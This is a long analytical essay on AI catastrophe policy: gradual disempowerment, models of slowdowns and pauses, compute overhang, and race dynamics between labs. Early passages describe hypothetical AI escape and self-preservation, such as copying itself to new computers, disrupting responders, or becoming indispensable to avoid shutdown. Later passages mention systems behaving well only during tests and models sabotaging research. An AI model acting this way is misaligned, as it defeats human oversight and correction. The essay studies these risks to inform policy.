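Recovery requires survivors, time to act and institutions that humans still control. Most accidents and attacks would leave all three. Even a very deadly attack would probably leave survivors. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, his team found that this was possible but extremely difficult, and that pandemics were a greater threat than nuclear war.

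An irreversible loss of control could leave billions of people alive but unable to recover. A health agency can contain an outbreak partly because a virus cannot anticipate the agency's plans. An AI system beyond human control might copy itself to new computers, disrupt the networks that responders use, or make itself so necessary to food and power supplies that nobody dares to shut it down. If it also became more capable over time, recovery would get harder with delay, unlike recovery from a blackout, which gets easier as repairs proceed.

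Sienicki and Sienicki examine the hopeful reply in a section called "Institutions Will Adapt". They accept that past adaptation is a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe, since aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators that manage serious hazards. But this record shows only that institutions can improve, not that they will do so in time.

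They describe the problem as a gap, G, between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

Suppose AI capability and institutions' capacity to control it both start at 10 on a common scale. Capability doubles every year, to 20 and then 40, while the capacity for control rises to 15 and then 20. Institutions have doubled their capacity in two years, yet the gap, G, has grown from zero to 20. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that no such scale exists, so G helps to organise the question without measuring the danger. Even a constant gap may be unsafe if the safeguards were too weak to begin with.

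The comparison with aviation is also limited because regulators and the industry could still apply what they learned after every crash. Institutions could learn in the same way from small AI accidents and from escapes that people manage to contain. After an irreversible loss of control, they could no longer apply the lesson, so they would have to be ready before it happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this danger is speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers gave that estimate only because their measurements were imprecise, and better measurements resolved the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones,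 so that a robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

Such tests should catch systems that misbehave openly, but they are less reassuring about a system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve, partly by examining the system's internal workings. If they are wrong, resilience offers little protection, and some measures that promote it could do harm. They concede that the open-weight releases they favour could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

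### Trading misuse for concentrated power

The same concession supports the view that institutions merely exchange one form of harm for another. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension between central control of AI and wide access to it inescapable. Central control guards against a runaway system or a terrorist but concentrates power, while wide access spreads power but also gives more people the means to do harm.

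Suppose anyone can download a model that helps to design pathogens. *AI and Cheap Weapons* calls this "Proliferation by Default", because falling prices will spread such systems unless somebody intervenes. If a government then bans these downloads and licenses three companies to keep the models under guard, most would-be attackers lose access and the risk of misuse falls.

The three companies, and the officials who supervise them, now have tools for research, hacking and surveillance that nobody else can match. Independent researchers can no longer inspect the models closely. If a president orders the companies to spy on opponents, journalists, courts and rival parties have much weaker tools to discover or resist it. This raises the risk of authoritarian lock-in. Removing the licences would reverse both effects.

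The result depends on how the two changes compare. In the invented figures below, the two catastrophes never occur together, so their probabilities can be added.

| Situation | Misuse | Lock-in | Either catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before licensing | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Licensing, no displacement | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Licensing, partial displacement | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Licensing, complete displacement | 2% | 8% | 10% |

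If the risk of lock-in rose above 8 percent, licensing would have increased the overall danger. Even replacing the risk of an attack with an equal risk of lock-in might make matters much worse, because the two harms differ in scale. A country can recover from an attack that kills a million people, but lock-in is permanent by definition.

Nobody can say with confidence which row of the table describes the real world. The ratings by Barnett and Scher fit the pattern of a trade, but they are judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that no probability of AI catastrophe has a sound basis. The mechanism still gives some guidance. An attacker who cannot buy DNA may turn to hacking instead, but denying a terrorist an AI model does not turn that person's effort towards dictatorship. Lock-in requires other people with other motives, so there is no reason why its probability should rise by exactly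 as much as the probability of misuse falls.

The design of the licensing system matters too. A commenter on *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* suggests spreading authority over a single AI project among many people, as governments do with nuclear weapons, so that no small group can misuse it alone. This could lower the risk of a coup while keeping most of the protection against terrorists.

Many other measures, such as DNA screening, whistleblower protection and early outbreak detection, do not concentrate power. They would be useful whether the main danger turned out to be a terrorist, a company or a government. Attackers might still look for a way around them, but the world is safer if the remaining routes are harder or less deadly. The claim that institutions can change only the form of harm is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is most plausible for policies that put dangerous AI in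 very few hands.

### When institutions no longer need people

A long chain of command protects the public because the people in it can refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if AI replaces these people, humanity could permanently lose its influence without a coup, an attack or any AI system that seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people at all. They think that visible pressures such as voting, strikes and boycotts matter less than institutions' dependence on people. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income in the United States, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. In South Korea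 and Taiwan, authoritarian governments educated their citizens because the economy required it, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

Competition could then remove this dependence step by step. Companies replace workers with AI because their rivals do. Taxes come increasingly from AI profits instead of wages, so a government loses less revenue when it neglects its citizens. Automated surveillance lets the government stop protests before they grow, and automated forces do not refuse to act against a crowd. Elections may continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. Each step can look like an improvement, with better services and less crime, and perhaps no single step alarms the public.

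People might remain comfortable while having less and less say in what happens, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford to live.

This is a harder problem for institutions than the blackout or the pathogen, because the institution that should protect people itself changes. Suppose a government responds to mass unemployment by sharing out the wealth that AI produces. Citizens now depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer needs their work. The policy solves an economic problem but makes people more vulnerable to political neglect. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. It is another case of displacement, this time between institutions.

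The closest real examples are rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on the economic risks of AI, cites them to support a "token tax" on AI, and recommends that governments pass it before they lose the incentive to care for their citizens. Acting early is sensible, but the tax would also provide revenue that frees a government from needing its workers. The design of the tax could matter as much as its rate. Putting the revenue in a fund that citizens own directly would leave them less dependent on the goodwill of later governments than putting it in the annual budget.

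Rentier states show that a government can become less responsive when it does not need taxes, but all of them still employ human soldiers and officials, so they cannot show what happens when a government does not need people. Evidence from AI itself is at an early stage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in the real use of language models, such as distorted beliefs about the world or value judgements that are not really the user's own. It distinguishes these patterns from ordinary reliance on advice, which may be harmless, and from the more permanent and structural disempowerment in Kulveit's scenario, although they could contribute to the latter if teams that use AI in this way outcompete those that don't.

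### Who would lose power, and who would resist

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of this but disputes the conclusion. It argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the humans who own the companies and machines, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn for themselves. It adds that the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies are few enough to negotiate with one another, and that reliable AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose control.

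According to the post, a convincing story of disempowerment therefore needs either AI that does not do what people want or a small group that ends up with all the power. The post's guess is that a world where the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either of those.

This reply is not very comforting for most people. If a few hundred owners and officials keep control while everyone else loses it, the institutions have still stopped serving the public. The disagreement is about whether those owners and officials would lose power too.

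In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asks why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI. Another participant doubts that good advice would be enough, because people often prefer not to hear unwelcome facts, and an AI system that follows their preferences will not give them the wisdom they lack. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a similar scenario in which customers choose flattering AI systems, companies compete to sell them and critics lose influence, and finds it more convincing than expected.

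The post also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to understand it and respond. That is an advantage over a sudden takeover only if people keep the means to respond. In Kulveit's account, people gradually lose those means, and voters and workers have less leverage with each year of waiting. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies would evade costly limits and countries without limits might become richer.

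The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, although past technologies provoked political movements and conflicts that changed how people used them. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. Fear of losing power to AI could also set off resistance long before anyone has lost it, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

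This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly. It is a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because the resistance could also be destructive. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology. A violent backlash that preserved human control would replace one form of harm with another.

Resistance also works best while institutions still need the people who resist. A strike can stop a factory that employs a thousand workers but not a fully automated one. While governments still depend on their citizens, it would be easier to secure voting rights, public ownership of AI, human control of the police and an agreement to slow the whole process down.

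## Mathematical models of what a slowdown achieves

A slowdown gives people time to make AI safer, but danger can also build up while they wait. Several economists and philosophers have modelled this trade-off, and most of the models covered here date from 2026. The numbers in them are judgments or illustrations, not measurements of real AI systems, but the models show what has to be true for a slowdown to work.

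### How extra months can add danger

State hazard builds up over time because each month that companies run a system gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance because nobody knows the properties of the stronger system yet. In the simplest models, a given advance carries the same step hazard whether it takes a month or a year.

To use invented numbers, suppose that reaching a much stronger system involves a total step hazard of 1.0, and that each month on the way adds a state hazard of 0.02.

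| Path | Step hazard | State hazard | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 18 months | 1.0 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 74% |
| Slowed to 30 months, nothing learned | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 80% |
| Slowed to 30 months, all hazard halved | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 55% |

Slowing down adds six percentage points of risk if nobody learns anything in the extra year. If researchers use the time to halve both kinds of hazard, the risk falls to 55 percent. They would have to remove 15 percent of the hazard to offset the added risk.

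Gan proves a general version of the result in the second row. If safety research produces no protection and running the systems carries some state hazard, a constant limit on the share of computing power used to build stronger systems always raises the total hazard.

### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes four rules that the United States government could impose on American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to serve customers, leaving none for training stronger models. The group regards this as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

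Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost of work that also benefited its competitors.

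The government could instead limit companies to using older AI models in their own research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when models are improving fastest. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

The last option limits the danger directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a threshold such as 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if governments could carry it out well. It would reward a company for withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer design, as well as for slowing down. But because the estimates rely on judgment, companies would press the assessors for favourable ones, and a government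 could more easily use a biased estimate than a compute limit to punish a company it disliked.

To illustrate the threshold, the group supposes that a full-speed takeoff would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. Takeoff here means the 18 months between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The risk limit might lower that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group puts the average risk for three companies at roughly 1 percent per company per month.

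The post does not show the calculation, but a 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing this by three companies and 18 months gives just under 1 percent a month for each company. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, each company's average would have to be about 0.6 percent a month. The permitted maximum would be higher than the average, because the group expects the early months to be safer.

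One percent a month is far more lenient than the limits in other industries. The post compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The fall from 75 to 40 percent is only an example, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

### A risk ceiling with a deadline

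Gan starts from these figures and asks whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the monthly hazard. The deadline requires each capability milestone to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. It stands in for competition with China, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

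In the model, an AI laboratory running at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Capability grows slowly at first and then faster, because stronger AI models speed up the research that produces their successors. About three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months.

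Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against the hazards of every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Each time S grows by 0.69, the hazard halves. Step hazard is the hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives the hazard per month. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research using the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only about 2.7 times as fast because returns diminish.

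The ceiling on the state hazard is 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.8 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months (using unrounded figures).

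The regulator has 30 months, made up of the 18 months of full-speed development and the 12 that the deadline allows. This leaves less slack than it seems, because the laboratory also needs compute to develop the stronger models. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months instead of 17.2, and the regulator could not keep both promises under any rule.

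Gan's solution is called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows its original development path, exactly a year late. Its compute has quadrupled during that year, so it can repeat the original capability research with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent goes into safety research.

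This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that threshold, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the productivity Gan assumes, the probability is 2 percent. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any policy can keep both promises.

Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years, and would receive nothing for the first 30 months. A version with 7.5 months of learning and some compute reserved for customers during the replay would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent. It leaves an 8 percent risk, but works only if safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

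Learn-then-replay has such a low risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling the whole time, the probability of catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed.

### The productivity of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan derives the 8.3 percent figure from the AI Futures Project's example, in which the cumulative hazard is 1.386 at full speed and 0.51 under the risk limit. Gan treats the limit as a 12-month pause at the start, and such a pause would lower the hazard from 1.386 to 0.51 if each month reduced it by 8.3 percent.

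The model therefore cannot confirm that a slowdown would reduce the risk to 40 percent, because it assumes this. It shows what else would follow if the judgment were right. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that today's AI models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a source of numbers that a regulator can rely on.

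The table shows how much the result depends on such assumptions. Gan tried versions of the four options in ten variants of the model, which differ in, for example, how productive safety research is, whether its results still apply to stronger AI models, and whether danger continues after takeoff.

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 lower |
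| Pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 21 to 68 lower |
| Only older models for AI research | 36 lower to 12 higher |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 74 lower to 24 higher |

The ceiling has both the best and the worst result in the table. It slows development only once the hazard is high, so if safety research is weak, the world spends many extra months with dangerous systems. The total risk can then rise even though the ceiling limits the hazard in each month. When research is half as productive as in the main scenario, the ceiling delays development by 25 months and raises the total risk by 6.6 points.

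The other rules in the table fix how the laboratory uses its compute or models, so their effects on dates are predictable but their effects on risk are not. A ceiling controls the monthly hazard, if assessors can measure it, but nobody knows in advance how long the delay will be.

Learn-then-replay also works only if the findings of early safety research still apply to later models. If half of those findings became useless as capability rose, the policy would need research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that the danger ends when takeoff ends, and leaves out how rivals would respond.

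### Bostrom's case for a short pause near the end

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that models of AI risk usually leave out the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if

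(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The inequality holds for any x below 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit, however. If people could expect only 60 years instead of 40, it would be 33 percent.

When safety improves with time, the question becomes how long to wait. Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

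Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 with it. If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk today is 50 percent. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a delay of about nine years, after which the risk is 19 percent. If it cuts the risk by 50 percent a year, four years are enough to reach about 3 percent. But if it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because too many people would die of other causes before the risk fell much.

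Bostrom then splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers can build superintelligence, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to become much more productive at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for perhaps another year, after which returns would diminish.

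He sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause in Phase 2 lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is also worth speeding up Phase 1 to reach this productive period sooner.

In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, a pause reduces risk most at the beginning. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about safety research. When Gan assumes that this research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of early knowledge no longer applies, the best 12-month pause starts in the tenth month. It lowers the risk from 75 to 27 percent, while an immediate pause lowers it to 30 percent. The AI Futures Project agrees with Bostrom on this point, because capable AI systems could help with safety research during a late slowdown.

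A late pause is harder to time because regulators would have to recognise the right moment during a few months of very rapid change. In Gan's main scenario, a pause with safety research at its usual level adds risk if it begins after about month 16, since the current model is already very dangerous by then and there is little future hazard left to reduce.

The most important objection to Bostrom's argument is that it counts only the interests of people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and for anyone who values their lives, even a small reduction in risk could justify a long delay. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, but in the new paper he leaves that perspective for later work. Living people's interests also differ, because an old or seriously ill person gains most from an early launch, while a healthy young person has more time to wait for a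 safer one.

Bostrom's main opponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, call for a global ban because they think superintelligence built today would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom's model doesn't refute them, since it also favours never launching if the risk is extremely high and safety work barely reduces it. The dispute is therefore largely about how big the risk is and how much it can be reduced.

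Ordinary medicine could also make delay much less harmful. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years without it. He draws no policy prescription from his models, partly because nobody can control the timing as precisely as he assumes in them.

### When faster growth lowers the total risk

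Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a much longer period, covering centuries of technological progress. They argue that faster growth usually lowers the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

Part of the argument follows from state hazard, which accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a dangerous stage of technology. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 percent a year until better technology makes humanity safe. If this takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 and the risk is 9.5 percent. If it takes 25 years, the risk falls to 4.9 percent.

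The other part is that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The hazard can then rise and later fall as the economy grows. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have described a similar one for pollution. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In the model, this prevents eventual catastrophe only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

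The benefit in their worked example is small. They choose settings that put today's hazard at about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival at about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how faster growth could be disastrous. Suppose technology makes the world more dangerous while safety policies improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. In one such case, where the hazard from technology grows slowly, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 86 percent. If technology grows fast enough, the cumulative hazard has no limit and catastrophe is certain. (The formula is theirs, with numbers added here.)

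This exception matters for AI because laws and regulators often take years to set up, however quickly the technology improves. The optimistic result requires policy to respond as technology advances, and it applies to accelerating all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down everything. A rule that slows frontier AI but not medicine or safety research is closer to that selective approach.

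In a December 2025 update of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, took this as a case against pausing and wrote that risk "is outrun", which goes further than the paper does. The newsletter itself quotes a passage explaining that faster growth adds risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of experiments, so the safest growth rate can have an upper limit.

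A participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, objected to an earlier version of the argument. The participant wrote that if the hazard is low today and the peak ahead is very high, stopping growth might be safer than continuing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that any constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe, but at 0.01 percent a year the average wait is 10,000 years. They also acknowledge that faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected life under some assumptions. Permanent stagnation is also very different from a two-year slowdown in AI.

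### Speed limits that respond to evidence

The models so far mostly assume that the planner knows how dangerous AI is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator who doesn't know this and also cannot see everything the company knows or wants.

In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people can find out which in two ways. They learn by doing when a company develops or deploys the technology on a larger scale, which is risky because the expansion is irreversible. They learn by waiting when evidence emerges over time at the same scale, such as a side effect that takes months to appear. Waiting delays the benefits if the technology is beneficial. The company is at least as well informed as the regulator but more willing to gamble, perhaps because it would keep much of the profit and bear little of the harm.

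The solution is an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum scale for each date and adjusts it as evidence comes in. In an invented example, a regulator lets a company offer a new AI agent to 100,000 users for three months. The limit then rises to a million if the incident reports are reassuring, and otherwise stays at 100,000.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator gets the best possible worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast a company can expand a technology, whatever the company knows and however much it likes to gamble, within the model's assumptions. The regulator sets the limit at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology directly and had only its own information. The company can go slower than the limit but not faster. If it goes slower, it probably has private information that the technology may be harmful. Because the company is more willing to gamble than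 the regulator, its caution is good for society too.

The paper also proves that, among the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon later. This is useful for an institution whose promises people might doubt. A company gains nothing by racing ahead or holding back to provoke a change in the rule.

The result also holds when waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, as long as doing so gets no easier at larger scales. But a regulator cannot use the proof to work out what speed is safe for a particular AI system. The proof also assumes a single company that cannot evade the limit, and the regulator still has to weigh the technology's benefits against its harms. Similarly, in Bostrom's models of safety testing, a rule that permits launch after good test results and delays it after bad ones does better than a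 fixed launch date, provided that decision-makers act on the results.

### The overhang objection

According to the overhang objection, a pause on frontier AI may not stop progress in chips and algorithms. When the pause ends, developers could use the accumulated improvements to make a sudden jump, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Bostrom adds that society would have had less practice living with weaker systems. In the extreme case, ordinary consumer computers would become powerful enough to run dangerous AI before the pause ended, and nobody could then control it.

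In Gan's model, a laboratory that pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its normal research share finishes takeoff only 5.2 months late, because its compute keeps growing during the pause.

This catch-up can reduce the risk even if safety research produces nothing during the pause. Under that assumption, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard in Gan's scenario, but the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 increases the risk, because the laboratory is then waiting with a much more dangerous model.

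The early pause helps only if step hazard is proportional to speed, so that developing twice as fast doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months. In slides on their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the alternative with an exponent, ζ (zeta). Hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ, so doubling the speed multiplies the total step hazard by 2^(ζ−1). The total stays the same if ζ is 1 and doubles if ζ is 2. In the second case, a step hazard of 1.0 becomes 2.0, which raises the probability of catastrophe from that source alone from 63 to 86 percent.

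No one has measured ζ for AI, but there are good reasons to think it could be above 1. Developers who make a year's progress in a month have less time to examine each system and learn from small failures before they build the next one. The overhang objection is therefore strongest against a pause that ends abruptly with no limit on what follows.

Learn-then-replay avoids the jump by making the laboratory repeat its original pace after the pause, using an eighth of its compute instead of half. An adaptive speed limit could do the same. Either way, the laboratory can use the extra chips for safety research or customers instead of faster AI development. But the rule has to stay in force after the pause, so it fails if the institution enforcing it collapses.

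The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements. A domestic slowdown might last about a year, but an international one could last for years or decades and leave a huge stock of unused compute, which the group calls "dry tinder". Its earlier plan for an international agreement, *AI 2040*, therefore included "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the countries would lose their chips if the agreement broke down.

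Training data and better algorithms that companies accumulate during a pause are harder to control than stockpiled chips. Even under the strictest of the group's domestic rules, a company could generate training data in advance, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A government can count data centres and limit how fast companies bring them back into use, but it cannot undo the discovery of a better algorithm. As a result, the longer a pause lasts, the less compute a dangerous system may need once the pause ends.

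## Whether competitors hold back: race models, laboratory games and proposed treaties

A developer that slows down on its own may only give the lead to a rival. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who discussed this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer that too, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Gan's model has a single laboratory, which obeys the rule. A slowdown that lowers the risk in that model could fail in practice because no developer is willing to go first.

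### How a race lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the first AI matters in the model, so the losers' precautions do not affect the risk.

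A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Each extra win is worth s × e, the value of a success that would otherwise have gone to the rival. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra point of risk. The gain and the loss balance when s is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. In general, with n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

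The table applies the paper's formulas to four cases.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in the first three columns of cases with μ = 1, and less enmity makes it safer. The last row shows that the race is also safer when skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners.

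Surprisingly, information adds risk. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by dropping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will do the same. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend merging teams and building trust between them, but warn that the secrecy that lowers risk in their model can make trust harder to build.

These percentages are much too high to be forecasts. The model assumes that an AI built without precautions will certainly cause a disaster, and that no team can leave or delay the race. In this model, an institution can therefore change the probability of disaster but not its timing.

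*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how competition also affects when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, arrives. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

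If there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains why in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). A firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes one, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could also explain why some AI companies invest billions in going faster but ask for regulation, which would bind their rivals too.

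In the model, extra resources always bring AGI forward, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety. A limit on computing power might then delay AGI but raise the chance that it goes wrong. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors see more promise in having fewer firms together with support for safety, or in a cautious public project that encourages private firms to be careful too.

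Other models differ on how far fear can restrain a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players fear coming second so much that they race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also lead firms to hold back so that they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves, although a large first-mover advantage still leads to premature deployment.

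### Stopping when a rival stops

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can watch one another and respond, which firms in the models of Armstrong and Bueno de Mesquita cannot do. Two firms advance at the same steady speed, and each can stop for good at any time. The hazard comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped, but both keep earning money from what they have built.

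A firm in this model compares the rate at which further progress would raise its profits with the hazard rate, which threatens to end them altogether. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of time and grows. If the two firms always split the market evenly, progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3, and both firms stop when the hazard reaches that level, after 1.0 units of time. The chance that a catastrophe has happened by then is 22 percent. If the leader takes a larger share of the market, a neck-and-neck firm's incentive rises to 0.8. The firms can then continue for 3.5 units, by which time the chance of catastrophe is 78 percent. (The settings are theirs, with the probabilities worked out here.)

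Even so, the race ends, and if each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, rational firms never go past this point. Each knows its rival will stop too, so neither loses much by stopping first. But the firms consider only their own profits, and the public might want them to stop much earlier.

If it takes long enough to detect that a firm has stopped, both firms may race forever, which makes a catastrophe certain. With faster detection they always stop eventually, and the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection time.

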